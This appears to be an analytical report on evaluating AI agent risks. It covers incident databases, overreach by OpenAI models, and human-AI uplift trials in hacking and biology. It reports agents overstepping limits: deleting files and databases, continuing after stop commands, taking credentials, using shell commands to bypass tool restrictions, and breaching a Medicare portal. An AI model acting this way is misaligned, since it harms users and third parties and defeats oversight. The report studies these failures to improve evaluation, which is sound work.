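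We can't tell from these figures how much more dangerous it is to turn approval off. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This is weak evidence that such sessions are no riskier than others, because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period, and people don't always mention their settings when they complain. A proper comparison would need the number of harmless sessions with and without approval.

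The other causes often occurred alongside weak review. Model errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218. In 77 reports, the agent could use a shell command to bypass a restriction on its built-in tools, for instance by reading a file with `cat` after the restriction had blocked the file-reading tool. A user who set the restriction could reasonably have believed that it protected the file.

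Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the time of discovery was known. But 40% of cases with a known outcome involved total or partial permanent loss. This weakens the argument that people can watch an agent instead of approving its actions, since noticing damage quickly may not be enough to undo it. The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower than 40%, because few people complain publicly about files they quickly restored.

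### When the user objects and the agent carries on

A person may also notice the problem in time and still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 42 of the incidents, someone tried to stop the system, raise an objection or hand the problem to a person, but failed to regain control.

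Most of the 42 cases provide little evidence about agents that take actions. In 25, the user took part in every exchange. In one of these, the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. The other 17 involved systems that worked more independently. In one, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

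A test with no person involved could have shown that this agent might delete email it should have kept. It would have missed the broken stop command, because nobody would have tried to use it. Evaluators can test a stop command without a human participant by having a script send it halfway through a task and checking whether the agent stops.

In another 60 incidents, 54 of them involving the more independent systems, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to act before it took effect. For example, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds, roughly as long as Yan's participants spent on a single request. Someone watching the commands would have had almost no chance of stopping the deletion.

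Approval steps can also fail without anyone approving carelessly. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to production. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. No reviewer had missed anything in a prompt, so a high catch rate among reviewers would not have helped.

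The person who could refuse an action may also have little reason to. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse this. Even a clear approval prompt would have been a weak safeguard for that customer, because the user wanted a place in the class.

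Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure both where a person took part in each exchange and where the agent led the work. They conclude that closer human involvement changes the form a failure takes but doesn't rule it out. Their data support this as a claim about what can happen, but can't show whether closer supervision makes failures rarer, because the databases favour dramatic and well-publicised cases and the more independent systems are mostly newer.

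They also criticise safety benchmarks for fixing the user's role and scoring only the model. They propose keeping the model and task the same while varying the supervision, then checking whether a user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. Such a test would probably expose a broken stop command or an inherited permission.

### A forecast of overreach before release

A test without a live supervisor can give a useful warning, as OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 shows. Before releasing the model in July 2026, OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions by its own staff and had GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 continue them with simulated tools. A monitoring model then graded the results. OpenAI was mainly looking for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

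GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though both did so rarely. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the new model, so the simulation predicted the change fairly well, at least for use inside the company.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three outside developers who complained after the release that they had lost local files or live data. One of them, Joey Kudish, said the model had completed his task correctly and then started a cleanup.

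Most of these users seem to have had little protection. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said the company had investigated a handful of reports. He said the model would try to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, to create a temporary folder, and then delete the home directory by mistake. The deletions were most common when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. These conditions closely match those of a test of an unsupervised agent's tendencies.

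OpenAI also ran a standard evaluation of whether the model overwrites a user's work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly below GPT-5.5. Replaying real sessions gave a clearer warning, probably because those sessions contained the vague instructions and obstacles that lead an agent to overreach. The replays predicted that overreach would become more common, but not this particular mistake or how many people outside OpenAI would lose files. OpenAI also cautions that its staff use the model differently from customers.

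In one case inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond a user's authorisation to delete three named virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, ended the processes running on them and removed working files. It stopped when the user objected, but some unsaved work may already have been lost. Reviewing the plan would not have prevented this, because the plan listed the right machines.

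### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

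The agent was a research model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), so this was not an ordinary customer deployment. Whatever supervision OpenAI had did not stop the breach or reveal it quickly. The company discovered it in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. This timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own account.

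In another case of late discovery, OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reading a log two months after an incident can help a company prevent the next one, but it is too late to stop the incident in the log.

A capture-the-flag exercise might have shown that the agent could exploit such a flaw, but not that it would do so during a research task. Testing for that would mean giving an agent an ordinary question, putting the answer on a poorly protected website, and recording whether the agent breaks in, gives up or asks for help.

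Evaluators could have thought of such a test without knowing anything about Medicare. While monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had already seen the agent respond to an obstacle by taking access nobody had given it. The user had only asked it to keep a job running, but when the job could not read its cloud files, the agent searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine. A test based on that pattern might well have revealed the general risk, though not which website an agent would attack.

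How well the target is defended also matters. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. The Medicare agent got in without an account or password by sending instructions through the portal's public reporting page. OpenAI has not said that it was a GPT-5.6 model, but for any agent with internet access, failure against hardened targets does not show how much harm the agent could do to weakly defended ones.

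## Trials of people and AI agents on hacking tasks

Approval steps offer no protection when the person giving approval is using the model to break into a computer. The risk then depends on how much of the attack the person and the model can complete together, and on whether that is more than the model can complete alone.

Researchers can't let volunteers attack real organisations, so they mostly use capture-the-flag challenges. In a competition, every team gets the same set, which may include breaking weak encryption, finding flaws in a website, or working out what a program does without its source code (reverse engineering). Teams compete for points within a time limit, and harder challenges earn more. Some tests link several steps into an attack chain, where each step depends on the one before, as in a real break-in. People and agents can attempt identical tasks, but usually nobody is defending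 the machine, and everyone knows that it has a flaw.

### RAND's trial with novices and technical users

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which they randomly assigned 157 participants to attempt hacking challenges with or without AI. The half with AI used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some of whom had security backgrounds.

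The trial included three attack chains, and AI's effect on completion rates was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

These results don't show that AI made no difference. Suppose 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about 30% of all 80 finished the easiest chain. A measured gain of 18 percentage points could then reflect a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 40 points. A trial with that much uncertainty can't meet the standard Vaccaro and colleagues set for calling a model safe.

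AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to continue more than they helped with every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Chance could explain these differences too, and AI may have changed who finished.

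The models' safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Unlike many autonomous evaluations, the trial therefore measured what models could do with their safeguards on.

### The same challenges with coding agents

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and model costs for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to work around hung processes.

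RAND changed three things at once, so we can't conclude that the people in the first trial had been holding the models back.

| | Trial with participants | Re-test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models available in August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | A chatbot | A coding agent that runs commands and reads the results |
| Role of the person | Worked on the challenge for up to eight hours | Gave a simple prompt and dealt with hung processes |

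Newer models could account for much of the gain. The UK AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of hacking task that a model can complete reliably, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would more than triple in the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026.

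The change from chatbots to agents could also matter a lot, because an agent can run a command, read the error and try again faster than a person can copy a message into a chat window. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test the older and newer models both as chatbots and as agents, with and without people. Neither RAND study included a group of novices directing agents.

The re-test is still strong evidence about risk. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without any hacking expertise can now solve all of these challenges if they can install Claude Code. They ran the agents themselves instead of recruiting novices, but their prompts needed no expertise, so the inference is fairly safe. The first trial's reassuring result was therefore out of date when RAND published it in May 2026, since agents could already do the tasks by April. Running the agents for less than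 $20 would have given an earlier warning than waiting for the trial.

However, the times and costs may be slightly too low, because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. A real attacker could also benefit from a system that someone else has broken into, but that run doesn't measure the ability to carry out the whole attack from the start.

### A live competition with the same models on both sides

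Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave people and autonomous agents the same models. They held a 24-hour competition at a university with 17 new challenges and 95 entrants, 41 of whom joined the study. Participants could use a chat assistant with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. Four autonomous agents attempted the same challenges with each of the three models, for a total of twelve agent entries.

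The best agent, a proprietary one running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, with about four hours of running time and $95 in model costs. Its score would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model would have tied for third.

The ranking is an imperfect comparison of agents with people using the same models, because the scoreboard covered all entrants and fewer than half of them were in the study. Many of the study's participants were beginners, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a competition. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge.

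The second-place result was also the best of twelve. With Sonnet 4.5, the four agents solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 challenges. The two weaker agents were specialised hacking agents that limited the model to custom or fixed tools, while the two stronger ones let it install and run whatever it needed. An evaluator who tested only the weakest agent would have put the model's ability at a quarter of the best agent's result. With Haiku 3.5, no agent solved more than three challenges.

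#### Why people got less out of the models

Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 chat messages from 38 participants and concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than the models' reasoning did. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work by trial and error with the AI. In practice, participants most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

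Participants with more experience using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with less. Skilled participants told the model what they suspected and passed on error messages it couldn't otherwise access. Novice AI users accounted for 91% of the cases where the model's safeguards interfered, sometimes because they worded an innocent request badly.

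People rarely questioned the assistant's suggestions. They typically returned a command's output within 23 seconds of the assistant suggesting it, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the chats and thought users were essentially relaying messages between the AI and the computer.

But poor prompting can't be the whole explanation. According to its developers, the best agent was also just told to "solve the challenge". Its built-in instructions encouraged long-term planning, and it could run commands, read the full results and keep going. The greater obstacle may have been having to pass information between the model and the machine by hand. If so, it should shrink as people switch from chatbots to agents, and trials that give volunteers only a chat window will underestimate the risk.

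The same problem appeared in a biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which standalone models outperformed novices with AI.

#### What an expert can add

A person who understands the task can help an agent solve challenges it would fail alone. The developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and stepped in when it got stuck. With their help, it solved two of them, raising its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough for first place.

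On one of these challenges, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, on a machine that didn't have one. In the second attempt, a person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the program's code instead. They also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later suggested that it look at more of the code, but the agent did the rest of the work itself.

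This is direct evidence against using an unsupervised score as an upper limit on misuse, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The developers knew their product well and had already seen where it failed. The agent also got another attempt, and it might have solved one of the challenges on its own. A fairer comparison would have given it the same extra time without help.

### Teams that chose how much to automate

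*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using AI in a competition across North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. In the main 2025 event, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. Some teams consulted a model and ran the tools themselves, some built agents that worked without help, and others combined the two.

| Way of working | Teams | Average challenges solved | Range |
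|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The order fits what Tang and colleagues found, with agents ahead of most people using chatbots, and agents with some human help ahead of agents alone. This is weak support because only five teams used agents and every team chose its own method. Xi and colleagues warn that the teams with more automation probably also had more security and engineering experience, so the gap doesn't show the effect of autonomy. The organisers offered bonus marks for autonomous systems, which may have attracted teams that could build them. The best team directing a model by hand solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team.

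The three groups may also have used different models, and better models could explain part of the agents' lead. Xi and colleagues list models only for the teams that directed their models by hand. About 58% of these teams used Claude, 37% GPT models and 16% Gemini, with some using several.

Even when a person was involved, they sometimes did little. In 29 of 48 conversations from the teams working by hand, the model led the problem-solving, and these 29 conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. A language model labeled who led each conversation, and human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 labels they checked.

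Reverse engineering was an exception to the agents' advantage. Neither autonomous team solved any of the three reverse-engineering challenges, while the hybrid teams solved four of a possible nine. Tang and colleagues also found that people did better than agents on this type of challenge. The numbers are small, but a model's overall hacking score may not show which tasks an operator would help with most.

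### Whether skilled teams gain the most

RAND's estimates suggest that novices may gain more from AI than technical users. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 briefing from the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, gives some evidence for the opposite. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges, held over three days in November 2025.

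Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as those without. Hack The Box puts the speed advantage across all teams at only 1.4 times, but that figure is doubtful. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI teams were slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

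The best teams, however, gained the least in challenges solved. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams across the whole field, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Both kinds of gain could be dangerous, because greater speed would let an expert attack more targets and a higher solve rate could let a novice carry out an attack that was previously too difficult for them.

The 3.2 figure probably overstates the typical gain, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5%, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 0.5% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 10, so they average 6, but the AI teams solve only 2.2 times as many challenges overall. Hack The Box also reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

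These comparisons all depend on which teams chose to use AI. A team that set up an agent for a competition may have been more committed than one that registered out of curiosity, and more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so they were more likely to include an exceptional one.

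Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 competition had an agent account, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove that agents made those teams better. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* notes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help.

Random assignment would deal with this problem, but Hack The Box's comparison also included no agents working entirely alone, so it can't show whether the experts improved on what their agents would have done without them.

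### The decisions attackers keep

Operators contribute partly by choosing where to look. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten lab challenges modelled on serious real-world flaws. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were very good at tasks with clear directions but did worse when they had to choose their own. SC Media reported that in one case an agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding a flaw that a human analyst exploited within about five minutes.

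A capture-the-flag challenge gives the agent a machine with a known flaw, so much of the choice of target is already made. The score may therefore overstate what the agent would achieve if it had to find its own target. It better indicates what the agent could do for an operator who has already chosen one.

A real espionage campaign divided the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic is highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the agent. Anthropic estimates that AI then did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The agent sometimes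 returned to its operators for review, but this human supervision did not protect the targets.

Even a few decisions can greatly change an attack's chance of success. Suppose a campaign depends on five decisions and fails if any of them is wrong. An agent that gets each decision right 70% of the time would succeed in about 17% of campaigns. If a person made those decisions instead and got each right 95% of the time, about 77% would succeed. An autonomous evaluation would measure only the 17% rate, even though the agent would do nearly all of the work in both cases.

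The operator also has to check the agent's claims. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The scorer in a capture-the-flag exercise immediately rejects an invented flag, but in a real attack someone has to find out whether the stolen information is genuine and worth having.

Anthropic can see only what attackers do with its own models, so its estimate may leave out work they did elsewhere. The operators were also probably skilled, so the campaign doesn't show that a novice could have succeeded with so few decisions.

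Operators may have less to contribute as models improve. Anthropic reported that in a June 2025 competition between technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more over the next two days. An expert might have helped a lot once it got stuck. By 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks.

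#### When someone defends the target

Most of these tests leave out the people defending the target. Even in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which used a live company network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The study's agent, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost, but there were too few participants for reliable statistical comparisons. They also had at most ten hours of active work, while most professional tests last one or two weeks.

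Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. AI may also be helping defenders, and testing attackers alone can't measure that help. A model that solves every challenge on an undefended machine could still fail against a well-defended company, whether it works alone or with an operator.

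## Trials of novices using AI in biology

To misuse AI in biology, a person would have to turn a model's advice into laboratory work. Two studies from early 2026 tested how much AI helps novices, and their results seem to conflict. In one, novices working in a laboratory completed the main sequence of tasks about as often with AI as without it. In the other, novices working on biology problems at a computer were several times as accurate with AI as without it, but they often scored lower than the AI alone.

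### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the laboratory trial for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI, then worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

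Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The trial mainly measured how many of them completed three core tasks that together stand in for recreating a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also lists the results for individual tasks, which look somewhat better for AI.

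| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Chance could explain any one of these differences. The strongest evidence of a benefit came from growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA.

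Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect is between a decrease of about a quarter and an increase of about 160% in the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

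The gain of 1.4 times per task can't simply be multiplied along a chain of tasks, because in this trial success at one task wasn't independent of success at the next. If it had been, only about 1% of the internet-only group would have completed all three core tasks, but 6.6% did. The same few capable people tended to succeed at every task. For the core sequence as a whole, the statistical model estimated a gain of 1.32 times, with similar uncertainty.

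#### Why AI helped so little

The participants' records suggest several reasons. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models also often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, so people with AI requested the right materials only about as often as people without it, though they sent in their first requests sooner.

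Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

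### What 153 people can and cannot show

The trial was too small to establish that AI gives novices no help in a laboratory. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

A power calculation shows how large the trial would have had to be. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a proportion *p*₁ of people succeed without AI and *p*₂ succeed with it, and let *p̄* be the average of the two. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

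n = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If 6% of novices succeed without AI and 12% succeed with it, a trial needs about 356 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's trial had groups of 76 and 77, so the same test would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it. With groups of that size, AI would have to raise the success rate from 6% to about 22% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

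Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their figure is higher mainly because they tested only for an improvement, which takes fewer people than testing for a change in either direction. Before the trial, they had planned for a much easier task and assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Groups of 75 people would have been enough to detect that difference.

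Even 356 people per group might be too few by some standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 5%. Detecting the same doubling at that level would take about 600 people per group. An eight-week laboratory trial with 1,200 novices seems impractical, so measuring progress through intermediate steps is a sensible alternative. Many more people reach those steps than finish the whole task, which makes differences between groups easier to detect. The drawback is that participants can get further with AI and still fail to finish.

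So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on these tasks in mid-2025, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate. It provides little evidence on whether AI made no difference, raised the success rate by half or doubled it. Its results, like those of RAND's hacking trial, are too uncertain to meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for calling a model safe.

Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, which made the trial easier than a real attack. But unlike a real attacker, they couldn't ask anyone for help online, work at home or take longer than eight weeks.

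### Biology problems on a computer

Researchers from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities ran the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices attempted eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

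The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than it is to most readers. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so a person who gets 5% right has odds of 1 to 19. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or by a factor of about three and a half. This is still a large gain, and far clearer than anything in the laboratory trial. The novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

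The study's size is also easy to overestimate, because its many answers came from few people. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47, with science and programming backgrounds, did the longer tasks, and most of them did only one. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting AI models, which a typical novice wouldn't have.

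#### Novices against the models alone

Standalone models often beat the novices who were using them, though not everywhere.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

To get the models' standalone scores on the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used the standard multiple-choice tools in Inspect and a plain prompt with no worked examples. Each question asked the model to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. This is closer to sitting an exam than to the work of an agent that searches, checks and tries again. For a long virology task, the researchers ran each of four models ten times and counted refusals as zero.

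Both choices probably made the models look weaker than they were. The novices could question several models for hours and use a research tool that searches the web, but they still did worse on some tests than a model answering a plain prompt. More elaborate elicitation would probably have widened the gap.

The comparison also exaggerates how badly people used the AI, because the researchers could see afterwards which model had scored highest, while participants had to choose without knowing. Claude Opus 4, for example, became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. Some of the gap may therefore come from participants picking a weaker model rather than misusing a good one.

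The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a person can add something to what the AI does alone, but leaked answers might explain at least part of that lead. A few participants found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

On the long virology task, people with AI did no better than people without it (53.4% versus 58.2%). All participants had received the most important published paper on the subject, so AI had less to add. This task is a poor basis for comparing people with models because the standalone models did not receive that paper and the researchers accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions.

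#### Why the novices fell short

About 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Although checking is sensible, a novice who can't tell good answers from bad ones may replace a good answer with a bad one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Accepting whatever the model proposes may be the best strategy available to an operator who knows little about the subject, but a person acting as a safeguard should not do this.

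The models' safeguards did little to stop the participants. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no indication that they had trouble getting past the safeguards. Some may have asked for nothing that would trigger a refusal, so this figure isn't quite a failure rate.

### From the model to the user to the bench

Even if a model is able to help with a biological attack, its user may fail to get the best answer out of it, or may get that answer and fail to carry it out. The computer-based study measured the first problem and found that users working with the model scored about half as high as the model alone on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The laboratory trial showed that little of AI's apparent knowledge turned into finished work.

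The laboratory trial can't show how much of the shortfall came from each source. The model can't do the laboratory tasks without a person, so there is no standalone score to compare with the 5.2%. Some failures came from the model's errors, such as the wrong DNA sequences. In other cases, the participant's technique may have been wrong even though the advice was right. To separate these causes, researchers could compare novices who have AI with novices who have a written procedure that experts know to be correct. If both groups failed equally often, better AI answers would hardly help.

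The distinction matters for predicting risk because the two losses should shrink for different reasons. The loss between the model and its user shrinks as people learn to use AI or let it work alone. For tasks done entirely on a computer, the model's standalone score is therefore the better guide to what a malicious novice could achieve. The loss between on-screen work and lab work is harder to reduce, but better visual guidance or laboratory automation could help. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because laboratory automation tools could change it.

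For now, a model's high score on a biology test overstates what most novices could do in a laboratory with the model's help. A high score is still a useful warning, because a model that fails the test is unlikely to give novices correct answers in the laboratory.

### Other trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

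If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The control group's result is unclear, because the paper gives it as three of five but describes only one additional success, which would make two.

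The study is more useful for what its staff saw. When they tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound, it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. They report that o1 seemed to solve this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people, because the studies will rarely be large enough for a formal test. That is reasonable for finding where AI helps, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

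The UK AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible laboratory plans for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

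The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, so it agrees with the large gains on computer-based tasks more than it contradicts Active Site's trial. The novices' success in the laboratory is harder to interpret without knowing how well similar people would have done unaided. In Active Site's trial, 55% of people without AI managed to grow cells, which many had expected to be too hard for beginners.

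### Trials in which people write plans

Most companies test uplift with written plans, because these are quicker and safer than laboratory work. Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* says the trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. It also criticises earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants, which may be enough to justify caution but not to show that a model is safe.

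#### Amazon's threshold study

A much larger study from Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), recruited 527 non-experts to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Some participants used an unnamed pre-release model, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

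Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" in advance. The model had to improve plans by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant, and this had to hold for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, so the biology plans did not show material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards and reports that the revised model no longer crossed the threshold.

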